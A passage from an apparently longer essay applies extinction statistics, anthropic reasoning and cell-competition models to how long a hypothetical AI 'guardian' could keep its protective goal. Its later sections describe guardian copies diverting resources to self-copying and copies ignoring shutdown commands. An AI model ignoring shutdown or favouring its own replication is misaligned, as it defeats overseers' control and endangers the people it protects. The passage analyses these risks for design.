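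The extinction hazard can be constant with age even if every species goes through a long and visible decline. Suppose species reach their peak at random, after *m* years on average, with the same chance of peaking in every year, and that each one takes as long to decline as it took to rise. A species then lasts more than *t* years only if it is still rising at *t*/2, which has probability exp(−*t*/2*m*). This is a constant hazard with a mean duration of 2*m*. Age alone doesn't indicate how close a species is to extinction, but a shrinking range does.

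### Tests on mammals, plankton and marine genera

Researchers had tested Van Valen's law on mammal families and genera (a genus is a group of closely related species), but apparently not systematically on mammal species until Žliobaitė did so in 2024. For each order of mammals, she tested whether the species' durations best fitted an extinction risk that rises with age, stays constant or falls. Constant risk fitted best in 16 of the 19 orders with enough data, including the six with the most fossils. Risk seemed to rise in the other three, which include armadillos and hyraxes, but all three have few fossils.

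Her test only picks the nearest of three patterns, so it could classify a moderate change in extinction risk as constant risk. She also found that hominin species, when analysed separately, seem to become more likely to die out as they get older. The data are sparse, however, and the result is closer to the usual mammal pattern when hominins are divided into fewer species.

The evidence against the law comes mainly from the sea, where older genera have tended to survive better than younger ones. One explanation is that a genus becomes harder to eliminate as it spreads or adapts. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, a preprint, test a simpler one: as in a population of animals or trees, the frail ones die out early. Their model works like this:

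1. Each genus gets a fixed toughness at random when it first appears.
2. At the end of each geological interval, the model removes as many genera as the fossil record says died out then, starting with the least tough.
3. The researchers compare the survival of older and younger genera in the model with the real record.

This version accounted for 25% of the variation in survival, but it made old genera too likely to survive. At one boundary, 256 million years ago, it removed only genera that had appeared in the previous 34 million years, while the real losses included some older ones. Tikhonov and colleagues then added luck, a random factor that raised or lowered each genus's toughness at each event. With the best-fitting amount of luck, the model accounted for 64% of the variation, and more than half of its extinctions were due to bad luck. When they also allowed toughness to grow or shrink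 over time, the fit hardly improved and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero.

So the overall extinction risk falls with age, contrary to Van Valen's law, even if no individual genus becomes safer. The result is based on averages across thousands of genera, so it can't rule out that some became tougher. It also applies to genera, not species, and a genus survives as long as any one of its species does.

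*Age-Dependent Extinction and the Neutral Theory of Biodiversity* (Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) explains the high risk of young species differently. Neutral theory treats all species in a community as equally good competitors whose numbers rise and fall by chance. A new species starts with few members, so it can easily go extinct. If its population grows, it becomes less vulnerable, but its competitors can still replace it. The model closely matches how long species of graptoloids, a group of extinct plankton, lasted. In the University of Kansas's *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species* (2024), James Saulsbury says that his theory and the Red Queen are "pretty similar", since in both, species compete for limited resources and keep replacing one another.

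Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that a good fit is strong evidence for the theory. In his model, species don't compete, and each population grows at a steady rate up to a ceiling while random changes in the environment push it up or down. With some settings, this model also makes young species more likely to die out. He points out that the Red Queen hypothesis is also compatible with a higher risk for young species, for instance if they are often renamed early or start out in a small area.

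Johnson's objection applies equally to the evidence for the Red Queen. Many processes can produce a straight line on Van Valen's plot, so the line is much better evidence for constant risk than for his explanation of it.

### Age in good times and bad

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the period studied. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* (2021) estimates a number that equals 1 if extinction risk is constant and exceeds 1 if the risk rises with a species' age. For dinosaur species over the whole Late Cretaceous it was 1.08, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.30, which fits Van Valen's law. For the last ten million years before the impact, when dinosaurs were already declining, it was 1.48, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.93. At 1.48, a species' extinction risk is about 40% higher than that of a species half as old.

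Insects show a similar contrast around the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) found no clear effect of age in the stable periods before and after the extinction, but a strong effect during it, with older lineages at greater risk. The stable periods support the law only weakly, because their intervals (0.6 to 4.7 and 0.7 to 3.2) are consistent with constant risk but also with a steep rise with age.

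Different methods can give different results even for the same animals. In Žliobaitė's analysis, the carnivore data fit a constant risk of extinction, while earlier work cited in the insect study found that young groups of carnivores were more likely to die out. *Origins of Biodiversity* (2016) attributes such disagreements partly to the quality of fossil databases and to how researchers define a species or genus.

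A constant extinction hazard is still a sensible first guess when nothing else is known about a species, though in some cases the hazard rises with age and in others it falls. A long and safe history did not protect old dinosaur and insect lineages, or the bristlecones that beetles killed, once conditions changed.

### A limit on humanity's natural risk of extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the constant-hazard model to set an upper bound on humanity's annual risk of extinction from natural causes. Because *Homo sapiens* has not gone extinct, they base the bound on how long it has survived. A high annual risk would have made such a long history very unlikely.

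Fossils show that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, our chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they think the true risk is probably lower than that too, but with much less confidence. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the limit of 1 in 87,000 falls to 1 in 870,000.

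A few fossils and one formula give useful limits on extinction risk, but the limits are too loose to show that a species like ours would probably last another million years. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be 32%. Even the lower of these two limits is about 11 times a guardian's allowance. The true risk could be far below either limit, but the method can't show how far.

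The lower limit also depends on changing the unit from a species to a lineage. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, while the line that led to living people continued. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is therefore a limit on the risk that such a lineage ends, and the risk for any one species of *Homo* could be higher.

To check their result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare it with the durations of related species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. With a constant hazard, a species would have a 33% chance of reaching a million years under the first median and a 49% chance under the second, not far from the 37% in the mammal example. These durations all fit the limits based on 200,000 years of survival. The fossil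 rates for mammals also fit, though the highest, 1.8 per million species-years, is above the limit of 1 in 870,000.

They also check whether natural disasters that could wipe out humanity happen more often than once in 14,000 years, which would cast doubt on their strictest claim. None of the disasters they list is that frequent. The closest are eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, which one estimate puts at one every 17,000 years. But people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit about once in six million years. They also consider the observer selection effect, which arises because only a species that has survived can study its own survival, and conclude that it probably doesn't distort the limits much.

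The method's greatest weakness is that it covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival can't be used to estimate the risk they pose. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, his lower figure would give an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest limit on natural risk.

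### Horseshoe crabs and a change of unit

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz argues that general intelligence has so far had a poor record as a means of survival. He compares the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* with 450 million years for horseshoe crabs, which is 1,500 times as long. He also cites 250 million years for crocodilians, more than 400 million for sharks and at least 2.7 billion for cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria.

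The factor of 1,500 comes almost entirely from comparing one species, *Homo sapiens*, with groups in which many species have come and gone. A comparison between groups would place humans among the vertebrates, which have existed for more than 500 million years, slightly longer than horseshoe crabs. A comparison between lineages would make all of these organisms equally old, because they all descend from LUCA.

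To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every species has a one in a million chance per year of dying out, and the same chance of splitting into two species. The chance that a single species lasts 450 million years is exp(−450), or about 1 in 10^195. The chance that it has any descendant species after *t* million years is 1/(1 + *t*), or 1 in 451 after 450 million years. If 1,000 species each founded a group, about two of the groups would still exist, although their species were no hardier than any others. Klotz's examples are also the record-holders. A great many other groups died out, so these survivors are no more typical than Methuselah is of bristlecone pines.

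*Homo sapiens* is still alive, so its 300,000 years are only its age so far. If species last a million years on average, a species has a 74% chance of reaching 300,000 years, so ours is not unusually old or young.

Some of the evidence in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* compares like with like. It cites Gonzalez-Voyer and others, who found that mammal species with larger brains are in greater danger of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. That supports Klotz's conclusion better than the horseshoe crabs do, though it may be better evidence of which animals cope badly with people than of how species survive over millions of years. The hominin durations are also a fair comparison, but they are ambiguous. They suggest that hominin species lasted for less time than a mammal rate of 0.4 extinctions per million species-years would give, but longer than a rate of 1.8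 would.

A series of upgraded guardians could last far longer than any one version, just as a group of species can outlast each of its members. But biologists call an animal a horseshoe crab if it has the right ancestors and body plan, even if much else has changed. A new version of a guardian could descend from the old one and closely resemble it but fail to protect anyone.

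## Life as a whole and what its survival shows

Horseshoe crabs look extremely durable because they are a group of species, and the widest such group is all of life. If the estimate for LUCA is right, life has existed without a break for about 4.2 billion years. That is 150 times as long as the unbroken record needed to show that a constant hazard is low enough for a guardian. Taken at face value, the record puts life's hazard below about 0.7 in a billion per year. Whether this is encouraging for a guardian depends on what survives when life survives, and on whether anyone could have found a different record.

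### The argument from self-producing systems

In *AGB's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, AGB (2020) asked for the best arguments that extinction risk will eventually fall to extremely low levels. On 5 January 2021, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt offered one based on the record of "autopoietic" systems that process information.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, meaning self-making, in the early 1970s. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and form a boundary that makes the system a distinct unit in space. A living cell is the standard example. Its enzymes make more enzymes and the materials of its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because the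 cars it makes don't regenerate the factory.

Cotton-Barratt's argument takes only a few sentences in the thread. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Life, multicellular life and sexual selection are all global systems that produce themselves and process information.
2. Each has continued since it began, even though species within it keep dying out.
3. Information-based civilisation is the next system of this kind.
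4. A new system of this kind will probably last, as the earlier ones have.

He concludes that civilisation may well continue indefinitely "in some meaningful sense", but adds that this might not be true of particular institutions, or of anything recognisably human. A guardian is a particular institution that exists to protect human beings, so even if the argument is sound, his caveat excludes most of what a guardian's designers would want from the argument.

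The class is also looser than Maturana and Varela's definition. Sexual selection is a process, with no boundary and no parts of its own to regenerate. Civilisation reproduces much of what it needs, including tools, skills and trained people, but it relies on other living things for food and oxygen. An AI-run civilisation would be even further from meeting the definition today. A post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog points out that AI exists only in hardware that people build and maintain. To continue without people, it would need robots to repair the machines, recycle their materials and mine replacements, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed.

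Even if all three earlier systems belong in the class, three successes are not much evidence. A simple rule estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 80% for three out of three. But the trials weren't independent, because if life had ended, multicellular life and sexual selection would have ended with it. Treating the whole history as a single success lowers the estimate to 67%.

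### How the choice of class changes the odds

AGB had started from a rule of thumb that gives something an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted already. If its age is *a*, its chance of lasting another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). AGB applied this to civilisation, which is about 10,000 years old, and got odds of roughly 0.001% for a billion years. The same rule gives very different results for older things:

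| Unit | Age so far | Chance of another million years | Chance of another billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 10,000 years | 1% | 0.001% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 17% | 0.02% |
| Life | 4.2 billion years | 99.98% | 81% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the thread that the result depended mostly on the choice of class. He thought it more reasonable to mix several classes, including intelligent life. For example, giving civilisation and life equal weight produces about a 50% chance of surviving a million years and a 40% chance of surviving a billion. Someone can be nearly certain of extinction only if they are nearly certain that the broad class is irrelevant. AGB hadn't considered intelligent life as a class before, and thought this was the point in the discussion most likely to change their view of the question.

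But the broad class may be irrelevant. Max Daniel replied to Cotton-Barratt that autopoietic systems include ants, organisms that reproduce without sex and perhaps even self-sustaining chemical reactions. Knowing that some such system will exist in a billion years tells us little about whether anything people care about will. If only bacteria remained on Earth, that would still count as a success in the bottom row of the table. Daniel found Cotton-Barratt's version more interesting because it predicts that each new type will last, a stronger claim than that some member of the class will.

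Christiano also used life in a way that avoids this problem. He called it an existence proof that highly reliable machinery can run for billions of years. One success proves that something is possible, however many failures there were. He compared doubts about a stable civilisation with early doubts about whether a computer could carry out trillions of operations without an error that ruined the result. All machines at the time made frequent errors, and bigger machines had more parts that could fail, but engineers found designs that worked.

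Unlike a computer, which is reliable if it gives the right answer, life has been reliable only in the sense that it has kept going. Most of LUCA's genome has changed beyond recognition. Life's survival therefore shows that self-maintaining machinery can last for billions of years, but not that it can pursue the same goal throughout.

### New types that may have left no trace

Daniel's other worry was survivorship bias. He imagined that two billion years ago a form of reproduction appeared that was as different from sex as sex is from simple copying, and that it died out after a thousand years. Nobody today would know about it. If 100 new types of system had arisen and 97 had vanished like this, people would count three successes out of three, when the true rate was 3%.

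Daniel guessed that biologists know enough about evolution to rule out a very large number of these failures, but he wasn't sure. Jonas Vollmer gave two further replies in May 2021. One was that sexual selection is a fairly simple solution to a specific problem, the slow evolution of long-lived organisms, so there may not have been many alternatives to try. This is a reasonable point about sex, but it doesn't cover failed forms of multicellular life.

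Vollmer also replied that many failures would imply many attempts, which makes it more likely that an information-based civilisation eventually emerges. That may comfort someone who wants some civilisation to exist, but it doesn't help the people of the present one, whom a guardian would have to protect on the first attempt.

### Why observers always find an unbroken record

The history of life as a whole has its own survivorship problem, because a planet where life has died out has nobody left to study its past. Suppose two galaxies each have a million planets where life begins, and intelligent observers take four billion years to evolve. In the dangerous galaxy, disasters such as nearby stellar explosions have sterilised all but one planet in a thousand by then. In the safe galaxy, nine planets in ten still have life.

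| | Dangerous galaxy | Safe galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Planets on which life begins | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with life after four billion years | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| Surviving planets with an unbroken record | 100% | 100% |

Every observer in either galaxy finds four billion years of unbroken life. No observer could have found a break, so none of them can tell from the unbroken record alone which galaxy they are in.

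The timing of life's origin raises the same difficulty. Life seems to have appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of conditions becoming suitable, but *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns against inferring from this that life starts easily. It explains that some steps towards intelligent life might typically take longer than the ten billion years or so that a planet like Earth stays habitable. Observers would then exist only on the rare planets where those steps happened early by luck.

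There is a limit to how much danger observer selection can hide, because somebody has to survive. According to Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, our galaxy has billions of small rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. If life began on ten billion of them, at least one should still have life after four billion years provided that

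10,000,000,000 × exp(−*h* × 4,000,000,000) ≥ 1

which means that *h* is at most 5.8 in a billion per year. This is about 18 times lower than a guardian's allowance. Even with a trillion such galaxies, the limit rises only to about 13 in a billion, still eight times below the allowance. Observer selection could therefore make life's hazard look many times lower than it is, but it could hide a hazard above the allowance only if the universe were enormously larger than that. Cosmologists can't rule this out.

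### The anthropic shadow

Observer selection can also distort estimates of disasters that are only sometimes fatal. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use the example of a supervolcanic eruption. Let *P* be the chance that one occurs in a given period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories in which humanity is still there to look back, the share with an eruption is

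*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or one in 11, find an eruption in their past, while the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of disasters that would certainly kill everyone. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow, and suggest that it may help explain why Earth has so few very large recent craters. Some hazards can be estimated without relying on Earth's history. For example, astronomers can look for asteroids directly, and the number they find doesn't depend on whether one has already destroyed the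 Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow doesn't bias these estimates, and that the calculation leaves out the evidence that survival provides. For example, suppose people have survived 22 periods and find two eruptions in their past, each of which had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in 11.

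- Given that people survived, finding two eruptions favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Surviving for 22 periods is much easier with fewer eruptions, so survival favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Two eruptions in 22 periods is one in 11, so the observed frequency was a good guide after all.

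Thomas defends using survival as evidence by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a planet where nobody is in danger. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no anthropic shadow affects her, and she can treat Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same conclusion, because it makes no difference that he couldn't have observed his own extinction.

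This is persuasive if Jill picked Earth in advance, but less clearly so if there are many planets and she noticed Earth only because it had survivors. In the two-galaxy example, a planet chosen at the start is 900 times more likely to keep its life in the safe galaxy, so the survival of its life is strong evidence that its galaxy is safe. A planet chosen from those with observers has an unbroken record in both galaxies, so its record is no evidence of which galaxy it is in.

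Whether people should think of themselves as living on a planet of one sort or the other is another reference class problem, and researchers still disagree about how to solve it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) claim in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. If the question is how often life dies out, a large enough class would seem to have to include the planets where it did. But the paper gives only intuitive arguments for its claim and leaves a formal theory to later work.

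### How lucky Earth may have been

Toby Tyrrell, an Earth scientist at the University of Southampton, tried to measure how much luck a planet needs to stay habitable. Earth has kept liquid water somewhere on its surface for three or four billion years, although the Sun now heats it about 30% more strongly than it did at first. If the loss of carbon from the air and oceans exceeded the supply by 25%, the oceans would freeze within only a few million years.

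Tyrrell's computer model generated 100,000 planets with random climate feedbacks, the processes that dampen or amplify a change in temperature. It then ran each planet 100 times, each time with a different starting temperature and different random shocks, such as asteroid impacts and eruptions. A run counted as a success if the temperature stayed between −10°C and 60°C for three billion years.

Planets stayed habitable in only 1.45% of all runs. About 9% of the planets did so at least once in their 100 runs, and just one did so every time. Roughly half of the planets that ever stayed habitable did so in fewer than ten runs (University of Southampton, 2020). A planet that stayed habitable on its first run had a 39% chance of doing so again.

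This 39% gives some support to both sides of the dispute about the anthropic shadow. It is 27 times the average success rate, so one long survival is good evidence that a planet has stabilising feedbacks, as Thomas would expect. But a typical survivor would be more likely to fail than succeed if its history were run again, so luck matters too. For a guardian, even 39% is high, because if the risk is spread evenly over three billion years, it amounts to a hazard of about 0.3 in a billion per year, or a 99.97% chance of lasting a million years.

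These figures describe Tyrrell's model, not Earth. The model tracks only temperature, and nobody knows how climate feedbacks vary among real planets. The overall success rate differed greatly among the 37 variants Tyrrell tried, but in every one the outcome depended on both feedbacks and chance. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, quotes Noah Planavsky of Yale calling the study "paradigm-shifting", while the geophysicist David Waltham was more reserved. Tyrrell writes in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that Earth scientists almost never mention observer selection, although cosmologists discuss it routinely.

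### Whether the biosphere maintains itself

The biosphere, meaning all living things and the places they live, may have lasted because life keeps the planet habitable. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed this in the early 1970s as the Gaia hypothesis. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock illustrated it with Daisyworld, a model planet with black and white daisies and a brightening sun. Black daisies absorb heat and do best when the planet is cold, so they spread and warm it. As the sun gets brighter, white daisies take over and reflect the heat. This keeps the temperature steady for a long time without any planning.

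Real organisms need not stabilise their environment. James Kirchner's 1989 critique distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which life has some stabilising effect, from a strong form, in which life is the main stabiliser of the climate. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) notes that critics accept that life changes its environment but deny that the changes always favour life. The paper also suggests that a planet may not need life to stay habitable. Rock weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, usually faster in a warm climate, and volcanoes put it back, which could work as a thermostat on a lifeless planet. The evidence for this thermostat is also mixed, as Tyrrell points out that weathering doesn't seem to have slowed as the Earth cooled over the past 66 million years.

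Another objection is that natural selection couldn't have produced a self-regulating biosphere, because there is only one and it doesn't reproduce. The biologist Ford Doolittle made this objection in 1981, but in a 2014 paper, *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia*, he argued that reproduction isn't necessary. If some things last longer than others, traits that help them last become more common among the survivors. This happened with Tyrrell's planets. None of them reproduced, but those still habitable at the end had much better feedbacks than the average planet at the start. This kind of selection is weak because it can remove bad designs but doesn't copy good ones, so improvements can't spread from one biosphere to another.

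In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children, the palaeontologist Peter Ward argued, contrary to Lovelock, that life tends to undermine itself. He blamed microbes for several of its worst disasters. Some of the evidence supports him. According to Tyrrell, the first organisms to release oxygen through photosynthesis and the first forests each triggered an extreme glaciation. But life recovered both times, so these episodes don't show that it is bound to destroy itself.

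Most of the dispute is now about how strong life's stabilising effect is and whether it outweighs the damage. The weak form of Gaia remains an open question, and several modelling studies support it. The strong form has much less support, and Tyrrell considers the Gaia hypothesis inconsistent with the latest evidence. The biosphere's long survival is therefore uncertain evidence for self-maintenance, since lifeless chemistry and luck may explain much of it.

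### When the whole survives and most of its members die

The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period killed up to 96% of species other than bacteria, according to older estimates that Ćirković and colleagues cite, but life as a whole survived. If each of 1,000 species had an independent 4% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.96 to the 1,000th power, or about 2 in 10^18, even though each species would have a 96% chance of dying out. Humanity is one species, so a system could preserve life very well and still fail to protect humanity.

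Cotton-Barratt modelled how size protects a population, assuming that each individual leaves 1.1 descendants on average and that the exact number varies at random. In the model, a line with one founder has an 82% chance of eventually dying out, but with 100 founders the chance is about 4 in a billion, so a large population is practically safe forever. He called the model too optimistic because it leaves out crises that affect everyone at once. He thought unavoidable natural crises of this kind might be very rare, but found it harder to put an upper limit on the risks that a civilisation creates for itself.

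## What keeps living systems going, and which of it a guardian would share

The five cases differ enormously in how long they last, and also in how much about them stays the same. This table puts them in order of duration:

| Case | Unit | Age or duration | Hazard per year | What stays the same | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | One polyp | Eight years observed; 5% might reach 1,400 | From 1 in 1,127 to 1 in 167 in the laboratory, leaving out accidents; about 13 in a pond | The body's form and working order, but not its genome | Predators, hunger, accidents and, in some strains, cold |
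| Bristlecone pine | One tree | Record of 4,857 years | Not measured; 1 in 360 would explain the record if there were a million trees | The dead wood and the tree's structure; no living cell is older than about 150 years | Drought, beetles, erosion |
| Mammals | One species | About a million years on average | About 1 in a million | A form similar enough for palaeontologists to keep the name | Competitors, changes in the environment |
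| Germline | A lineage of cells | About 4.2 billion years | Unknown, because failed lines left no trace | The genetic code and other functions that cells can't live without | Sterility, or the death of every descendant |
| Life as a whole | All living things | About 4.2 billion years | Below 0.7 in a billion, taking the record at face value | Basic chemistry | Nothing so far |

Not ageing is fairly common. According to *Horizons in the evolution of aging*, germ lines and several kinds of organism show no decline with age, although ageing can be hard to see in the wild because so many animals die of other causes. The level of the risk of death varies far more than how that risk changes with age.

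Further down the table, the durations get longer and less stays the same. A guardian would have to last at least as long as a typical mammal species without losing its goal. The closest precedent is the genetic code, which has barely changed in about four billion years because a cell that altered it would normally die. A guardian's goal has no such protection unless its designers provide it.

### Spare copies with and without replacement

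Nearly everything in the table, apart from the pine's dead wood, lasts because something replaces the parts that fail. Having plenty of spares, which is easy to confuse with replacement, helps surprisingly little.

Suppose there are a million copies of a guardian, each with a mean life of 220 years, roughly that of a laboratory hydra. They fail independently and nobody replaces them. While *n* copies are left, the average wait for the next failure is 220/*n* years, so the mean time until all of them are gone is

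220 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 220 × 14.4 ≈ 3,200 years

A million copies last only 14 times as long as one. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds about 500 years, so an average lifetime of a million years would require about 10^1974 copies, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Replacement changes this completely. The next table gives the mean time until every copy is gone, if the surviving copies can replace a failed one and the process takes either ten years or a month on average:

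| Copies | No replacement | Replacement takes ten years | Replacement takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 years | 220 years | 220 years |
| 2 | 330 years | 2,750 years | 290,000 years |
| 3 | 403 years | 42,000 years | 510 million years |
| 4 | 458 years | 710,000 years | 1 trillion years |

Three copies with prompt replacement last about 160,000 times as long as a million copies without it. Speed matters so much because all three are lost only if the other two fail before anyone replaces the first one to fail.

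Hydra are an extreme case of this kind of replacement, because so many of their parts can rebuild the rest that no part is irreplaceable. Even if researchers separate a hydra's cells, the cells can clump together and form a polyp again, according to *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra*.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a plan to keep copies in many places and replace each one as it is lost. The paper argues that such losses are usually obvious, because somebody sees the earthquake or the machine stops working. If a copy could fail unnoticed for ten years, the institution would be in the middle column of the table instead of the right-hand one.

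### Failures that copies share

These figures assume that copies fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of a copy's failures come from a cause that destroys every copy at once. Such a cause would strike once every 22,000 years on average, so the set's mean life couldn't exceed 22,000 years, however many copies it had and however quickly it replaced them. For the guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, fewer than one in 43,000 of a copy's failures could come from such a cause.

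Several defences can also fail together inside one body. In the hydra strains that decline in the cold, Russo and colleagues describe simultaneous problems with the recycling of damaged cell parts and the animal's resident microbes. They suspect that a few common signals link these failures, but nobody has shown this directly.

Identical copies of software also share the same bugs. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. When power is centralised, a hack might cause worldwide damage that it couldn't cause in a more divided world. Running several different designs would reduce this risk but make the copies harder to check against one another, since a difference between two designs might be deliberate.

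A system of interdependent parts can also wear out as a whole. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* cites earlier work in which networks of failure-prone parts, both living and engineered, age and eventually collapse. Even a perfectly stored program needs power stations, chip factories and machines to repair them, so a guardian might age even though its software doesn't.

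Yaman Kayadibi (2026), in *A Long-Run Persistence Theory for AI Systems*, argues mathematically that an AI system could run through infinitely many cycles while its "structural age" stays bounded. But this age is a weighted average of penalties for inconsistent parts, and the formula caps each penalty, so even a system in which every part had almost completely failed would have a finite age. The result follows from how structural age is defined and provides no evidence about how long a real system would work.

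### Competition among cells

Replacement keeps a body healthy only if the new cells are better than the ones they replace. In many animals, competition among cells helps ensure this. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes the classic case in fruit flies. Flies develop fairly normally when all their cells have only one copy of certain genes for making proteins. But when such cells grow among healthy ones, the healthy cells recognise and engulf them. Disrupting this competition makes flies age early, and enhancing it makes them live longer.

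Nelson and Masel (2017) argue in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* that competition between cells still can't keep a body going forever. Their model gives each cell two traits. Vigour is how much work the cell can do, and cooperation is how much of that work it does for the body rather than for itself. Random damage usually lowers only one of the two.

- If cells don't compete, the ones that lose vigour stay in place and build up until the body fails.
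- If cells compete, vigorous cells replace weak ones. But a cell that stops cooperating saves the cost of helping the body, so it out-competes even the healthy cells. Cancer is the obvious example.

In Nelson and Masel's simulation, loss of vigour was 100 times as common as loss of cooperation. When they turned off loss of cooperation, competition maintained a population of healthy cells indefinitely. With it back on, competition slowed the early decline, but uncooperative cells eventually spread. Requiring two damaging events instead of one to disable a trait only delayed this outcome. *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer* (2022) also concludes that an intermediate amount of competition is best, and that it delays ageing without preventing it.

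Uncooperative cells can take over a population with only a small advantage. If they leave 1% more descendants in each round of division, a type that starts as one cell in a million makes up half of the population after about 1,400 rounds. The same arithmetic would apply to copies of a guardian that compete for hardware. If a variant gained the same advantage by diverting a little of its resources from protecting people to copying itself, and copying happened once a year, it would grow from one copy in a million to a majority in about 1,400 years, which is 0.14% of a million years.

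### Whether the argument shows that ageing is inevitable

Mitteldorf, who also builds models of ageing, objects in *In the press this week* (2017) that a model can show that something is possible but never that it is impossible, since nature may not follow the model's assumptions. He points to trees, molluscs and other animals whose risk of death falls for years at a time. He also argues that mutations in body cells contribute little to human ageing, and that the proof doesn't specify how long the decline takes. He says it must take more than 80,000 years, because Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that is a single clone, is that old.

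Pando's age is very uncertain, but the general point about timing is right, and Nelson and Masel accept it. They write that tissue structure, immune defences and backup genes might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates", and that their model doesn't show how large the decline is. They also suggest that plants might do better than animals because rigid tissue keeps cancerous cells from moving around, which makes competition among cells less dangerous. Their argument is therefore compatible with the eight years of hydra data and the healthy tissues of old bristlecones.

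The part of the argument that matters most for a guardian is about the supply of new cells. In the thymus, an organ where immune cells mature, new cells from the bone marrow displace older ones that have become weaker and more prone to cancer. While this continues, competition between cells can improve both vigour and cooperation. It fails in the long run because the stem cells in the marrow deteriorate too.

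A digital original doesn't have to deteriorate, so a guardian could keep restarting copies from it. This removes one assumption behind the claim that decline is inevitable. The claim would still apply to anything operators couldn't reset, such as knowledge that the working systems need to keep. It could also apply to the equipment that does the resetting. Nelson and Masel make the same point about cells, whose repair systems can also be damaged.

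Safeguards can also create new ways to cheat. A body controls its cells partly by signalling the faulty ones to kill themselves, which gives an advantage to any cell that ignores the signal. If a guardian relied on shutting down suspect copies, a copy that ignored the command would have the same advantage.

### Selection among guardians

Nelson and Masel argue that animal lineages can survive, even if competition inside a body eventually favours uncooperative cells, because nearly all multicellular organisms pass through a single-cell stage. Competition among sperm, pollen or other single cells removes many defects in basic functions. A mutation that makes cells uncooperative can survive this stage, but every cell of the resulting body then carries it, and that body competes badly with others.

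*Multicellularity in animals* describes experiments on *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose cells normally live alone but can gather to form a stalk topped with spores. The cells in the stalk die, so a line that contributes fewer of them can produce more than its share of the spores. When researchers made selection act within groups, these lines spread. Under natural conditions, selection among groups limits their spread.

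A single guardian made of identical copies has no variation for selection to act on. *AGI and Lock-in* presents this mainly as an advantage, since programs copied without errors can't evolve into something like a disease. It acknowledges that systems with different experiences would still differ somewhat, and relies on testing and resets to keep those differences small. But a guardian without selection would have no automatic way to remove defective copies, so it would have to detect and replace them deliberately.

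A population of separate guardians would have selection, at least in principle. Each could protect a different region, and when one failed, a copy of a successful neighbour could replace it. There are three difficulties with this:

- Selection learns only from failures, and here a failure means that a guardian didn't protect its people. If the catastrophe is global, no other guardian is left to take over.
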